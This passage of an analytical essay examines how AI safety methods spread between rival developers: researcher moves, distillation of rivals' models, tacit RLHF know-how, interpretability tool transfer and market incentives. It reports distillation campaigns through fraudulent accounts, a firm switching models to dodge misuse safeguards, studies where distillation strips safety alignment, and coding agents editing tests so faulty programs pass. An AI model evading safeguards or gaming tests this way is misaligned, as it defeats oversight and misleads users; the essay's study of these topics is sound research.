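When a company cites a rival's safety method, the citation shows that the method reached the company, but not how thoroughly the company applied it or why. RLHF makes models more useful as well as safer, so a developer can adopt it without any interest in safety. *TuCo* (2025) describes how several open models were trained. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were trained partly on safety data, while Mistral and Vicuna were trained only to follow instructions. Zephyr-Gemma was trained on preference data, as in RLHF, but the examples focused on helpfulness rather than harmlessness.

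Of the cases above, Meta's comes closest to showing that a rival used safety work to improve safety, because Meta trained its safety reward model on Anthropic's Harmless data. But the case doesn't give a value for the spillover rate, β. To estimate β for this dataset, Meta would have had to train the reward model with and without Anthropic's comparisons, train a chat model with each version, and measure how much safer the first chat model was. It would then have had to estimate how much of its own labelling would have produced the same improvement.

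Published reports can also understate how much developers borrow from rivals. Companies have no general duty to credit them, and those that publish little about their training leave few traces of what they borrowed. Reports can overstate borrowing when a developer found a method on its own and cited the earlier paper out of courtesy. Their dates are also an imprecise guide to when a developer learned of a method. DeepSeek described its use of Constitutional AI two years after Anthropic's paper, but its engineers could have read the paper on the day it came out.

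### Researchers who change employers

Researchers can carry safety methods to competitors when they change employers, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote the 2017 paper that applied human preferences to modern reinforcement learning. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. A third, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, in May 2024, to Anthropic, which by then employed half of the six.

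Leike had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. When he joined Anthropic, he said he would keep working on several of the same problems, including how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which his OpenAI team had published on a few months earlier. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. Schulman was the lead author of the paper that introduced proximal policy optimisation, a training algorithm that became standard in RLHF and that Meta used for Llama 2. He left Anthropic after about six months for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab.

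A researcher who joins a competitor brings more than a paper contains, such as which ideas failed and which problems the old team thought most promising, and can start sharing it on the first day. The new employer pays a salary and gets only what that person knows. The old employer keeps its documents and the remaining staff's knowledge, but it loses the researcher's future work, which it wouldn't lose by publishing a paper.

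California law makes it easier for researchers to move between rival developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, and the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that forbid employees to work for a competitor, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since January 2024, employers also cannot enforce such clauses in California if the employee signed them in another state. Companies can still sue over stolen trade secrets, so a departing researcher may not take confidential files or reveal a secret training method. Researchers can use their general skill and judgement at a new employer, but the boundary between these and trade secrets is often unclear.

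The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Individual firms lost some secrets, but the region as a whole learned faster. The rules are different in Britain, where Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used non-compete clauses to keep some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. After a year, much of what those people knew about AI would be out of date.

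Researchers can also pass on knowledge without changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers consult people at competing firms because much specialised know-how is never published, working it out again is slow and expensive, and engineers at firms that make similar products are the most likely to have it. These conversations leave almost no record, so nobody knows how much safety research spreads through them.

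### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can also learn from a finished model by asking it questions. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distils a rival's model without permission.

OpenAI began to complain publicly about this in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is a request and the model's answer to it. By September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and describing much larger campaigns. It gave these figures for five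 of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from resellers. MiniMax allegedly ran its own resale service through a shell company. On 8 September, American agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the private reasoning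 that the company's models produce before they answer.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies making the accusations. Anthropic traced the campaigns against it through account records and network data that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI linked part of its case to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, rejected Anthropic's earlier accusation against Alibaba, telling the Chinese newspaper Global Times that distillation is a widely used technique and that the accusation is an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that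 distillation undermines them. The published traffic volumes also do not establish how much the student models gained.

If Anthropic's account is right, this route is very fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The copier pays for access and training, but Anthropic says copying takes a fraction of the time and money that independent development would.

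A developer that copies a rival's model also chooses what to collect, and DeepSeek was apparently willing to take Claude's skills while replacing behaviour that didn't suit it. The campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding, reasoning and software tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which could in principle pass on some of Anthropic's judgement about good behaviour. But it asked, too, for politically acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid topics censored in China.

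A developer's safeguards can make copying harder. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards against misuse spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which they thought had weaker protection.

### Whether safe behaviour carries over

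Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that models built through unauthorised distillation were unlikely to retain its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". This must be true of safeguards that are separate from the answers a rival collects to train its own model, such as a filter that runs outside the original model or a system that bans suspicious accounts. Whether the rival's model also loses the original model's tendency to refuse harmful requests has to be tested by experiment.

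Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, simulated the unauthorised copying of a medical model. They sent 48,000 medical questions to the model, Meditron-7B, and trained a general-purpose Llama model on 25,000 of the harmless answers, at a cost of about $12. The trained Llama model acquired much of Meditron's medical skill but gave unsafe answers to hostile prompts more often than Meditron did, and more often than it had before training. The experiment is a weak test of whether safety can transfer, because Meditron failed on most of the hostile prompts and the training data contained no refusals to imitate.

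Student models can become less safe even when both they and their teachers start out with safety training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on harmless instructions, each with a larger model from the same family as its teacher. For comparison, they also trained the small models on the same instructions without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two safety tests after training in the models' usual conversation format.

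| Student and test | Before training | Trained without a teacher | Trained with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

All three students became less safe. In three of the six rows, training without a teacher did about as much damage as training with one, so some of the loss probably came from further training on harmless material rather than from distillation. In the other three, both Llama rows and Gemma on HarmBench, training with a teacher produced an increase more than twice as large. The format also mattered. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers that divide a conversation into turns, Gemma's figure on SORRY-Bench rose only to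 19.2, although Llama's on HarmBench still reached 29.8. A rival's copy could behave differently, since its student would come from another model family and might have had less safety training to lose.

Some traits pass unintentionally from a teacher model to a student model trained on its outputs. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on the 2025 discovery of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's hidden traits from data unrelated to those traits. This effect is unlikely to make competitors' models much safer, because the 2025 experiments found it when teacher and student started from the same underlying model, or very similar ones, and rival developers usually start from their own.

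A developer that wants a safe student model can use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher corrects them, so the student learns from its own mistakes. *SafeSteer* (2026) used this approach with a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. Its students became safer without copying the excessive refusals. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) extends the idea to small teachers that learned safety from the start of their training, and tests whether larger students can acquire that safety and keep it through later training.

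These methods work most easily for a developer that runs the teacher model on its own computers, because the corrections usually rely on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. A company that secretly collects a rival's answers generally sees only the text. It could still prompt the rival's model for examples of safe refusals and train on those, but it would do so only if it wanted its own model to refuse.

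## Safety know-how that is hard to copy

A safety method that developer A publishes does not always work for developer B. B may lack a skill that A's researchers never wrote down. A's tools may fit only A's model, and some methods need records that only A's customers generate. Each obstacle lowers the spillover rate even when A publishes everything it can.

### Skill that never gets written down

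The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and a beginner who has read a good explanation still falls off. Polanyi thought scientists depend on the same kind of skill.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 but did not announce it until 1970 because the work was classified. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

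In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later people at the five North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included unpublished internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

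One reason was that the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be cut very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that talking to each other could have saved about six months and £2,000.

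Some of the knowledge missing from the papers was not tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and researchers at competing universities answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. Collins also acknowledged that a new experimental field was unusually well suited to his argument. The barrier weakened over time, as companies began to sell the laser and a later article gave scale drawings and part numbers. Even then, an American group that wanted to follow the article first telephoned its authors, and switched to a different electrode material as a result.

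Other techniques have taken much longer to spread. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, but nobody in the West could repeat the result until 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### The details that make RLHF work

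Software should be easier to copy than a laser, because a developer can share its complete code. OpenAI did this for its 2019 experiments with RLHF. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to repeat them. Some of the original data had been lost or corrupted, and the old code ran on only one type of rented machine. When Hugging Face's engineers rewrote the code for PyTorch, a newer software library, the same settings trained the model differently.

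They traced the difference to Adam, the routine that adjusts a model's parameters. Adam divides each adjustment by a measure of how large recent adjustments were before this division, plus a small constant. PyTorch shrinks that constant early in training, so the first adjustments can be much larger. Under the usual settings, the constant is about a thirtieth of its full value at the first step. The table compares the original code with both versions after two rounds of training.

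| Measure | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | Hugging Face's corrected Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate shift in the model's predictions | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of changes large enough to be capped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest rise in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

Once corrected, the new code closely matched OpenAI's results on writing-style tasks. The problem was worse in the larger of the two models that Hugging Face compared, so a team that tested its code only on a small model could miss it. The engineers did not try to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation results in full, because training was brittle and one run took almost four days, or nearly $3,000 of rented computing.

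*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) returns to summarisation, using a later OpenAI project from 2020, and lists more than 20 details that matter. For example, many programmers pad short texts to a standard length with the same marker that ends a text. Because training ignores padding, the model then never learns to stop, and its summaries run on. Huang and colleagues had to guess at some of OpenAI's other choices, such as how it reused its limited set of examples.

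Their two larger models outperformed the one OpenAI had released. An AI judge preferred the best model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two training runs of the smallest model went wrong even as the training score rose. The model learned to write sentences with no spaces between the words, and the judge preferred its summaries less than 20% of the time. A less experienced team might have mistaken the rising score for success.

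Developers are still working out such details. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, notes that popular open-source RLHF tools implement the same algorithms very differently. Published advice also conflicts. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) points out that one paper recommends rescaling rewards by comparing each answer with others to the same question, while another recommends comparing it with the whole batch. According to *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), small inconsistencies in numerical precision or settings can ruin a run, often only after the developer has spent heavily on computing.

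The remedy is to write the details down. *Rufus-Air* (2026) criticizes reports for disclosing least about the details a team most needs, and it provides a full training recipe. Verma's book *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists failures from training on one or a few chips, including a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Both mainly concern reasoning and the use of software tools, but safety training uses much of the same machinery.

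Attempts to repeat a result help turn tacit knowledge into written knowledge. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists who repeat earlier experiments, observes that replication forces them to think about which skills the original depended on. The RLHF checklists similarly put engineers' tacit knowledge in writing, and every developer can use a checklist once it is public. More than three years passed before OpenAI's summarisation method had a public checklist. In AI, tacit skill therefore mostly delays copying, and it protects new methods better than old ones.

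### Tools that fit only one model

Interpretability tools face a different obstacle because they work on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one thing in those numbers, such as a sign that a request is malicious. A dictionary, usually built with a network called a sparse autoencoder, separates the numbers into many features, some of which a person can recognise and name. Two models may represent deception with different combinations of numbers, so A's deception probe could give meaningless readings on B's model.

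A monitor that uses a probe also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Suppose A chooses a threshold that 0.1% of harmless conversations exceed, which produces 1,000 false alarms per million. If harmless conversations score a little higher on B's model and 2% exceed the same threshold, B's reviewers get 20,000 false alarms per million. To choose a better threshold, B must first score a large sample of its own conversations.

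Researchers have tried transferring work from one model to another instead of redoing it. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports experiments with a stitch, a simple mathematical map from one model's activations to another's. In one test, the researchers moved steering vectors between two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, one several times larger than the other. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's activations to change what the model does, in this case to make it answer in a language other than English. The transferred vectors worked about as well as vectors made for the receiving model in some languages, but had almost no effect in others.

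Few languages fell in between, so a developer that moved a safety tool this way could not rely on an average success rate. It would have to check each feature separately, which requires many of the same labelled examples as building the tool from scratch. Answering in another language is also much simpler than deception, and the test was favourable because both models came from the same company. Fitting a stitch requires activations from both models, so B could not make one for A's model unless A released the model or supplied the activations.

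There is also some evidence that different models share useful structure. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that smaller models with dictionary features could predict the behavior of larger models. A developer might therefore use a small open model to help oversee a large one. But the result does not establish that the two models work alike internally, since both are given the same text and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

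This barrier largely disappears when two developers build on the same model. Google has published dictionaries for Gemma 2, and anyone who adapts a Gemma 2 model can start from them, although further training may make the dictionaries less accurate. Frontier developers train their own models and keep most of them closed, so they benefit least from one another's dictionaries and probes, though they can still learn from a paper how to build such tools.

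### Data that only a product generates

Some safety methods depend on data that a developer gets by having customers. Users' reactions supply preference labels for RLHF. Misuse logs show how people try to get around safeguards, and incident records show what went wrong when they succeeded or when the model failed on its own. A competitor can copy a filter's design from a paper and still lack the examples needed to train and test it.

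Makers of autonomous vehicles have a similar resource in their records of crashes and near-crashes, which they rarely share. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations during 2023 for *My Precious Crash Data*. Each interview lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Six interviewees worked in the traditional car industry and six in specialised autonomous driving, and three of the twelve also had academic posts.

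All twelve interviewees saw benefits in sharing data. One said it was wasteful for so many test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area to "collect the same data over and over". They did not regard privacy as the main obstacle, since most already blurred people's faces, and they thought existing tools could handle the technical problems. Yet none reported using outside crash data to design vehicles, and they were mostly unwilling to make their own crash data public.

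Their main worry was how much a rival could learn from the data beyond the crashes themselves. Sandhaus and colleagues identified four things that it could reveal:

- how a company defines a dangerous event
- how it builds its machine-learning systems, including sensors and features not yet on sale
- where its vehicles fail
- who might be legally responsible for a crash.

One interviewee's team, for example, searched its recordings for people lying on the ground, because cyclists and motorcyclists often end up there after a serious collision. A rival that saw which recordings the team had kept could work out what the team had searched for and run the same search on its own recordings.

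The interviewees also thought that finding and labelling dangerous moments had turned raw recordings into private property. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Another interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market. The interviewees agreed that safe roads were a public good, but they saw knowledge of how to make vehicles safe as a competitive advantage.

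Sandhaus and colleagues recruited their small, Western sample through personal contacts, which may have favoured people willing to talk. If so, the industry as a whole could be even more reluctant to share. The study records what employees believe and does not measure how much safer a competitor's data would make any vehicle.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that applies the study to AI companies, points out that car buyers already demand safety and that the technology's narrow purpose makes early regulation more likely. Companies must also demonstrate safety before putting autonomous vehicles on the road. These pressures make safety data more valuable to a carmaker than to an AI developer. But AI logs may be harder to share, because they contain private conversations, and removing a person's identity from a conversation is harder than blurring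 a face.

AI data also varies in how useful it would be to a rival. Preference labels lose value as models change, which is why Meta kept collecting new ones for Llama 2 even though it had Anthropic's. Records of attacks may be more useful to a rival, since someone blocked by one developer can try the same trick on another. Developers can also replace some of this data. Constitutional AI reduces the need for human labels, and hired testers can attack a model before anyone else does. Academics who study autonomous driving have little access to company records, so they simulate crashes or reconstruct them from police reports. Such substitutes are weakest for problems that nobody has thought of yet, which are often the ones real users find.

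### Why copying takes research

A company that already does similar research can overcome many of these obstacles more easily. In articles published in 1989 and 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's research produces new results and also builds its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to use other people's findings. This capacity accumulates, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, even if everyone else publishes. The laboratories Collins studied fit the theory, since the number of visits each one needed depended partly on the expertise it already had.

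Absorptive capacity can reverse the main result of the four-developer model. There, with β = 0.5, each developer did 0.7 units of safety research, compared with 1.0 when nothing leaked. Now suppose that a developer doing x units can use only a share x/4 of what reaches it, so that it would need to do 4 units to use everything. Its safety is then

x + β(x/4) × (the sum of its rivals' efforts)

With the other values unchanged, each developer now chooses 1.43 units, more than it would with no leakage at all. One more unit of A's research raises A's safety by 1 directly and by a further 0.54 because A can use more of what its rivals have learned. The rivals can use only 36% of what reaches them, so the unit helps them less than before and A loses 0.11 in business instead of 0.3. Each developer's safety rises from 1.75 to 2.19.

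The share x/4 is an assumption, and a less demanding assumption would have a smaller effect. If any engineer could apply a method straight from the paper, the original result would hold again. Zou, Ertug and George combined the results of many earlier studies in 2018 and found that absorptive capacity strongly predicted innovation and the transfer of knowledge between firms. But the link with innovation was stronger in studies based on surveys than in those based on records, so part of it may reflect how managers describe their own companies.

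The theory is plausible for frontier developers because they constantly have to judge new methods. When a published method fails, a team that has trained many models can often tell whether the problem is the idea or the team's own code. A team without that experience may abandon a good method. It may also adopt a bad version of one, as someone watching only the score in Huang and colleagues' failed runs might have done.

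### Cheaper copying with AI agents

AI agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, can now do some of this work. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, a test in which agents had to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent tested at the time earned 21% of the marks. Agents have become far more capable since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

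AI agents weaken the barrier of tacit skill more than the other barriers to copying. They can read every published checklist, compare their code with other versions and try many settings without tiring. A company with few experienced researchers can rent agents and gain some of the absorptive capacity that would otherwise take years to build. Each trial still uses computing power, though, and finding a fault that appears only in a large model may require training one.

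Coding agents help less with the other two barriers. An agent can rebuild a probe for B's model from A's paper, which saves B labour, but B still needs suitable examples to train the probe and set its threshold. If those examples come from A's misuse logs, B can't produce them by writing code. As code becomes easier to copy, data from real use will probably make up a larger share of what A can keep to itself.

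### Stronger incentives and weaker copies

A barrier's effect on safety depends on whether developers can overcome it through research. If they can, as in the example with absorptive capacity, the barrier encourages each developer to do more research, and all four can end up safer. A barrier that research cannot overcome, such as lack of access to a rival's incident records, works more like a lower spillover rate (β). In the original model, lowering β from 0.5 raises effort but leaves every developer less safe.

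Both examples assume four equal developers. Suppose instead that one of the four can afford only 0.2 units of safety research, while the others still do 1.43 each. If it could use everything that reached it, its safety would be 2.34, nearly all of it from its rivals' research. With absorptive capacity in the model, it can use only 5% of what reaches it, and its safety is 0.31. A small developer may also have too few customers to learn from its own incidents and too little money for the failed runs that teach a team what a paper left out. Publishing a method therefore helps least where help is most needed, and the users of these developers and the public bear much of the risk.

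## Safety work that pays as a product feature

In the four-developer model, v is what a developer earns from each unit of its own safety. The examples set v at 1, half the unit's value to society, which may be too low. Companies don't want to buy an AI model that leaks their files or misleads their customers, so a developer that prevents such failures can charge more or win more business. On this view, much safety research is ordinary product development and needs no more outside support than work on a faster model.

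However, paying customers correct only one of the two market failures, because A's customers pay for A's safety but not for what B learns from A. If v is 2, customers pay a developer the full value to society of each unit of its own safety. With β = 0.5, each developer then does 1.7 units of research instead of 0.7, but the best amount is still 5.

### Who gains from the work

Some safety work mainly benefits the company that buys the model. Buyers want fewer wrong refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, such as a pharmacist's question about lethal doses. They also want resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. A successful attack might make an assistant forward a company's inbox to a stranger. Buyers also want coding agents that don't cheat by, for example,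 editing a program's tests so that a faulty program passes. These failures mostly harm the buyer, who often discovers them within days, so reducing them gives a developer a selling point.

Other safety work protects the buyer's customers. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer false information about a loan, the customer loses money first. The bank loses only if the customer complains, leaves or sues, so it will pay for prevention only to the extent that it shares the loss.

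Work that lowers the risk of a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who have never used AI. Examples are tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and research on detecting a model that works against its developer. The company that buys the model gains little more from this work than a company that buys nothing. (Researchers who study AI companies' publications have used similar reasoning to ask which safety topics companies have an incentive to pursue.)

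The same safety work can serve several groups. Resistance to prompt injection protects the buyer of an AI assistant and any customers whose records it can read. If the assistant helps run a power station, that resistance also protects the public.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their business and its main risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, says that the company's safety-focused positioning may attract enterprise customers, but warns that precautions could slow its capability gains relative to rivals.

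Neither statement measures anything. Companies list risks generously to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they have an obvious reason to tell investors that expensive safety work attracts customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's filing downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because the company wants to sound as normal as possible.

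Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It can therefore fund safety research that it expects to lose money on, so the amount it spends is weak evidence that such research is profitable.

Some precautions delay releases. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown. But on 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *Anthropic’s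 next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the next model was delayed by six weeks and that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that AI companies should estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. Some computing bills continue during a delay, and the company may already have promised customers a delivery date. A delay may give customers a safer model, but those who can't wait can buy from a rival.

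A safety policy can also drive buyers away. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is fighting in court. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says its public positions could bring it worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The dispute is about limits on use rather than research, but a customer may also object to a technical safeguard because it restricts what the customer can do.

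### Whether buyers pay more for safety

Nobody seems to have measured how much more buyers will pay for a safer model, although several surveys come close. Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American business decision makers in July for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Their main criteria for choosing AI products were accuracy, security and compliance, and many were open to changing platforms. A developer with a better record on these points could probably win some of them over. But accuracy concerns ordinary mistakes as well as dangerous ones, and buyers who ask about security may mainly want to keep company data private.

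Anthropic's growth may have come from its models' capabilities rather than their safety. In April 2026 it passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an investment firm's survey of chief information officers, attributes a large part of Anthropic's growing share of corporate spending to coding, and reports that the officers also praised its progress in writing, reasoning and analysis. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* adds that data security was one reason some of the surveyed firms preferred proprietary models, and that trust in frontier developers had grown. That trust helps both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gives neither much reason to be safer than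 the other.

Buyers also weigh price and quality against safety. One technology executive told Axios that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential". Mowshowitz links Anthropic's weaker growth in the third quarter of 2026 to several unpopular models and a strong model from OpenAI.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed individual users about what they would pay for AI agents. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay anything. Each additional unit on the trust measure was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a positive monthly payment. Among people who were willing to pay, trust had no clear link with the amount. If safety works the same way, it brings in new customers without allowing a higher price. The study measured trust in AI generally, so it does not show whether people would choose a developer with a better safety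 record.

An experiment could directly measure how much buyers value safety. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), participants made six choices between two hypothetical AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much people would pay for each feature. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies the same technique to ethical principles. Adding the rate of serious errors to the features would give an estimate for safety, although people spend hypothetical money more freely than their own.

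### Tsoy's model of a provider and its clients

Nikita Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how demand from business customers could pay for safety. The model has one provider, which trains a language model, and several client firms that use it and compete for the same consumers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider loses nothing directly. Events happen in this order:

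1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The clients compete by deciding how much to sell, which determines prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider knows at the first step that it can charge a higher fee at the second step for a safer model. It therefore earns money by preventing accidents, even though those accidents would cost it nothing.

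A client gains from safety because accidents add to the cost of each sale. In the model this added cost is b/Tʰ, where T is the total amount of safety training behind the client's chatbot, b is the cost when T is 1, and h measures how quickly training reduces accidents. Let c be the price of a unit of the client's own training, and G the profit it gains when its cost per sale falls by one unit. Unless the provider has already done more, the client brings the total up to

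T = (hbG/c)^(1/(1 + h))

G is larger for one client than for the whole industry, because a client with lower costs takes sales from its competitors. With four clients whose products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), G is twice what it would be if the clients cared about their joint profit. If h is 1, each client then aims for about 1.41 times the level of safety that would maximise industry profit. This matches the four-developer model at β = 0, since the clients can't copy one another's training.

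More competition can also reduce safety work. In this example, going from two clients to four widens the gap between the safety work clients do and the amount that would suit the industry, but it lowers each client's total by about an eighth. Each client makes fewer sales at a thinner margin, so it gains less from preventing accidents.

The provider's incentive is different because its training helps all the clients at once. Suppose a unit of training costs each of the four clients 10 but costs the provider only 1. The provider's data fits each client's business less well, so n units of its training do as much for a client as √n units of the client's own. Suppose also that each client wants the equivalent of 50 units of its own training and will do whatever the provider doesn't. The provider's training then saves each client 10√n, or 40√n in total.

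The industry would gain most from 400 units of provider training. But if the provider and the clients have equal bargaining power and agree on a flat fee, the provider collects only half of the saving. It therefore chooses its units of training, n, to maximise 20√n − n, and stops at 100. Each client then does 40 units of its own, instead of the 30 it would do if the provider did 400. The chatbots are just as safe, but the training costs the industry about 1,700 instead of 1,600.

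When the clients do no training of their own, nobody makes up for a shortfall in the provider's safety work, so the result is less safety. But the provider may not underinvest in that case, because it receives a share of what each client gains by taking business from the others. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may invest too little.

Charging per token instead of a flat fee also reduces the training the provider does, from 100 units to about 77 with the same numbers. Each sale then costs the client more, so the client sells less and loses more than a dollar of profit for each dollar it pays. The provider can therefore collect less of the saving. When the provider does too little training, the clients would be better off jointly paying it to do more, but negotiating fees separately does not produce such a payment.

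Tsoy also argues that if switching is costly, competition between providers lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, because a rival's offer reduces the fee by the same amount however much training the provider does. That reasoning fails if the rival can copy the training. If developer B can match each of developer A's improvements immediately, A's clients can threaten to get the same safety from B, so A can no longer charge more for improving safety.

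Tsoy limits the model to smaller errors that decrease predictably with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risk. The main results also leave out harm to consumers that no client has to pay for. The model therefore supports the claim that markets pay for chatbots that give fewer bad answers about cancelled bookings, but it provides no evidence about the safety work that matters most to the public.

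### Rare failures and shared losses

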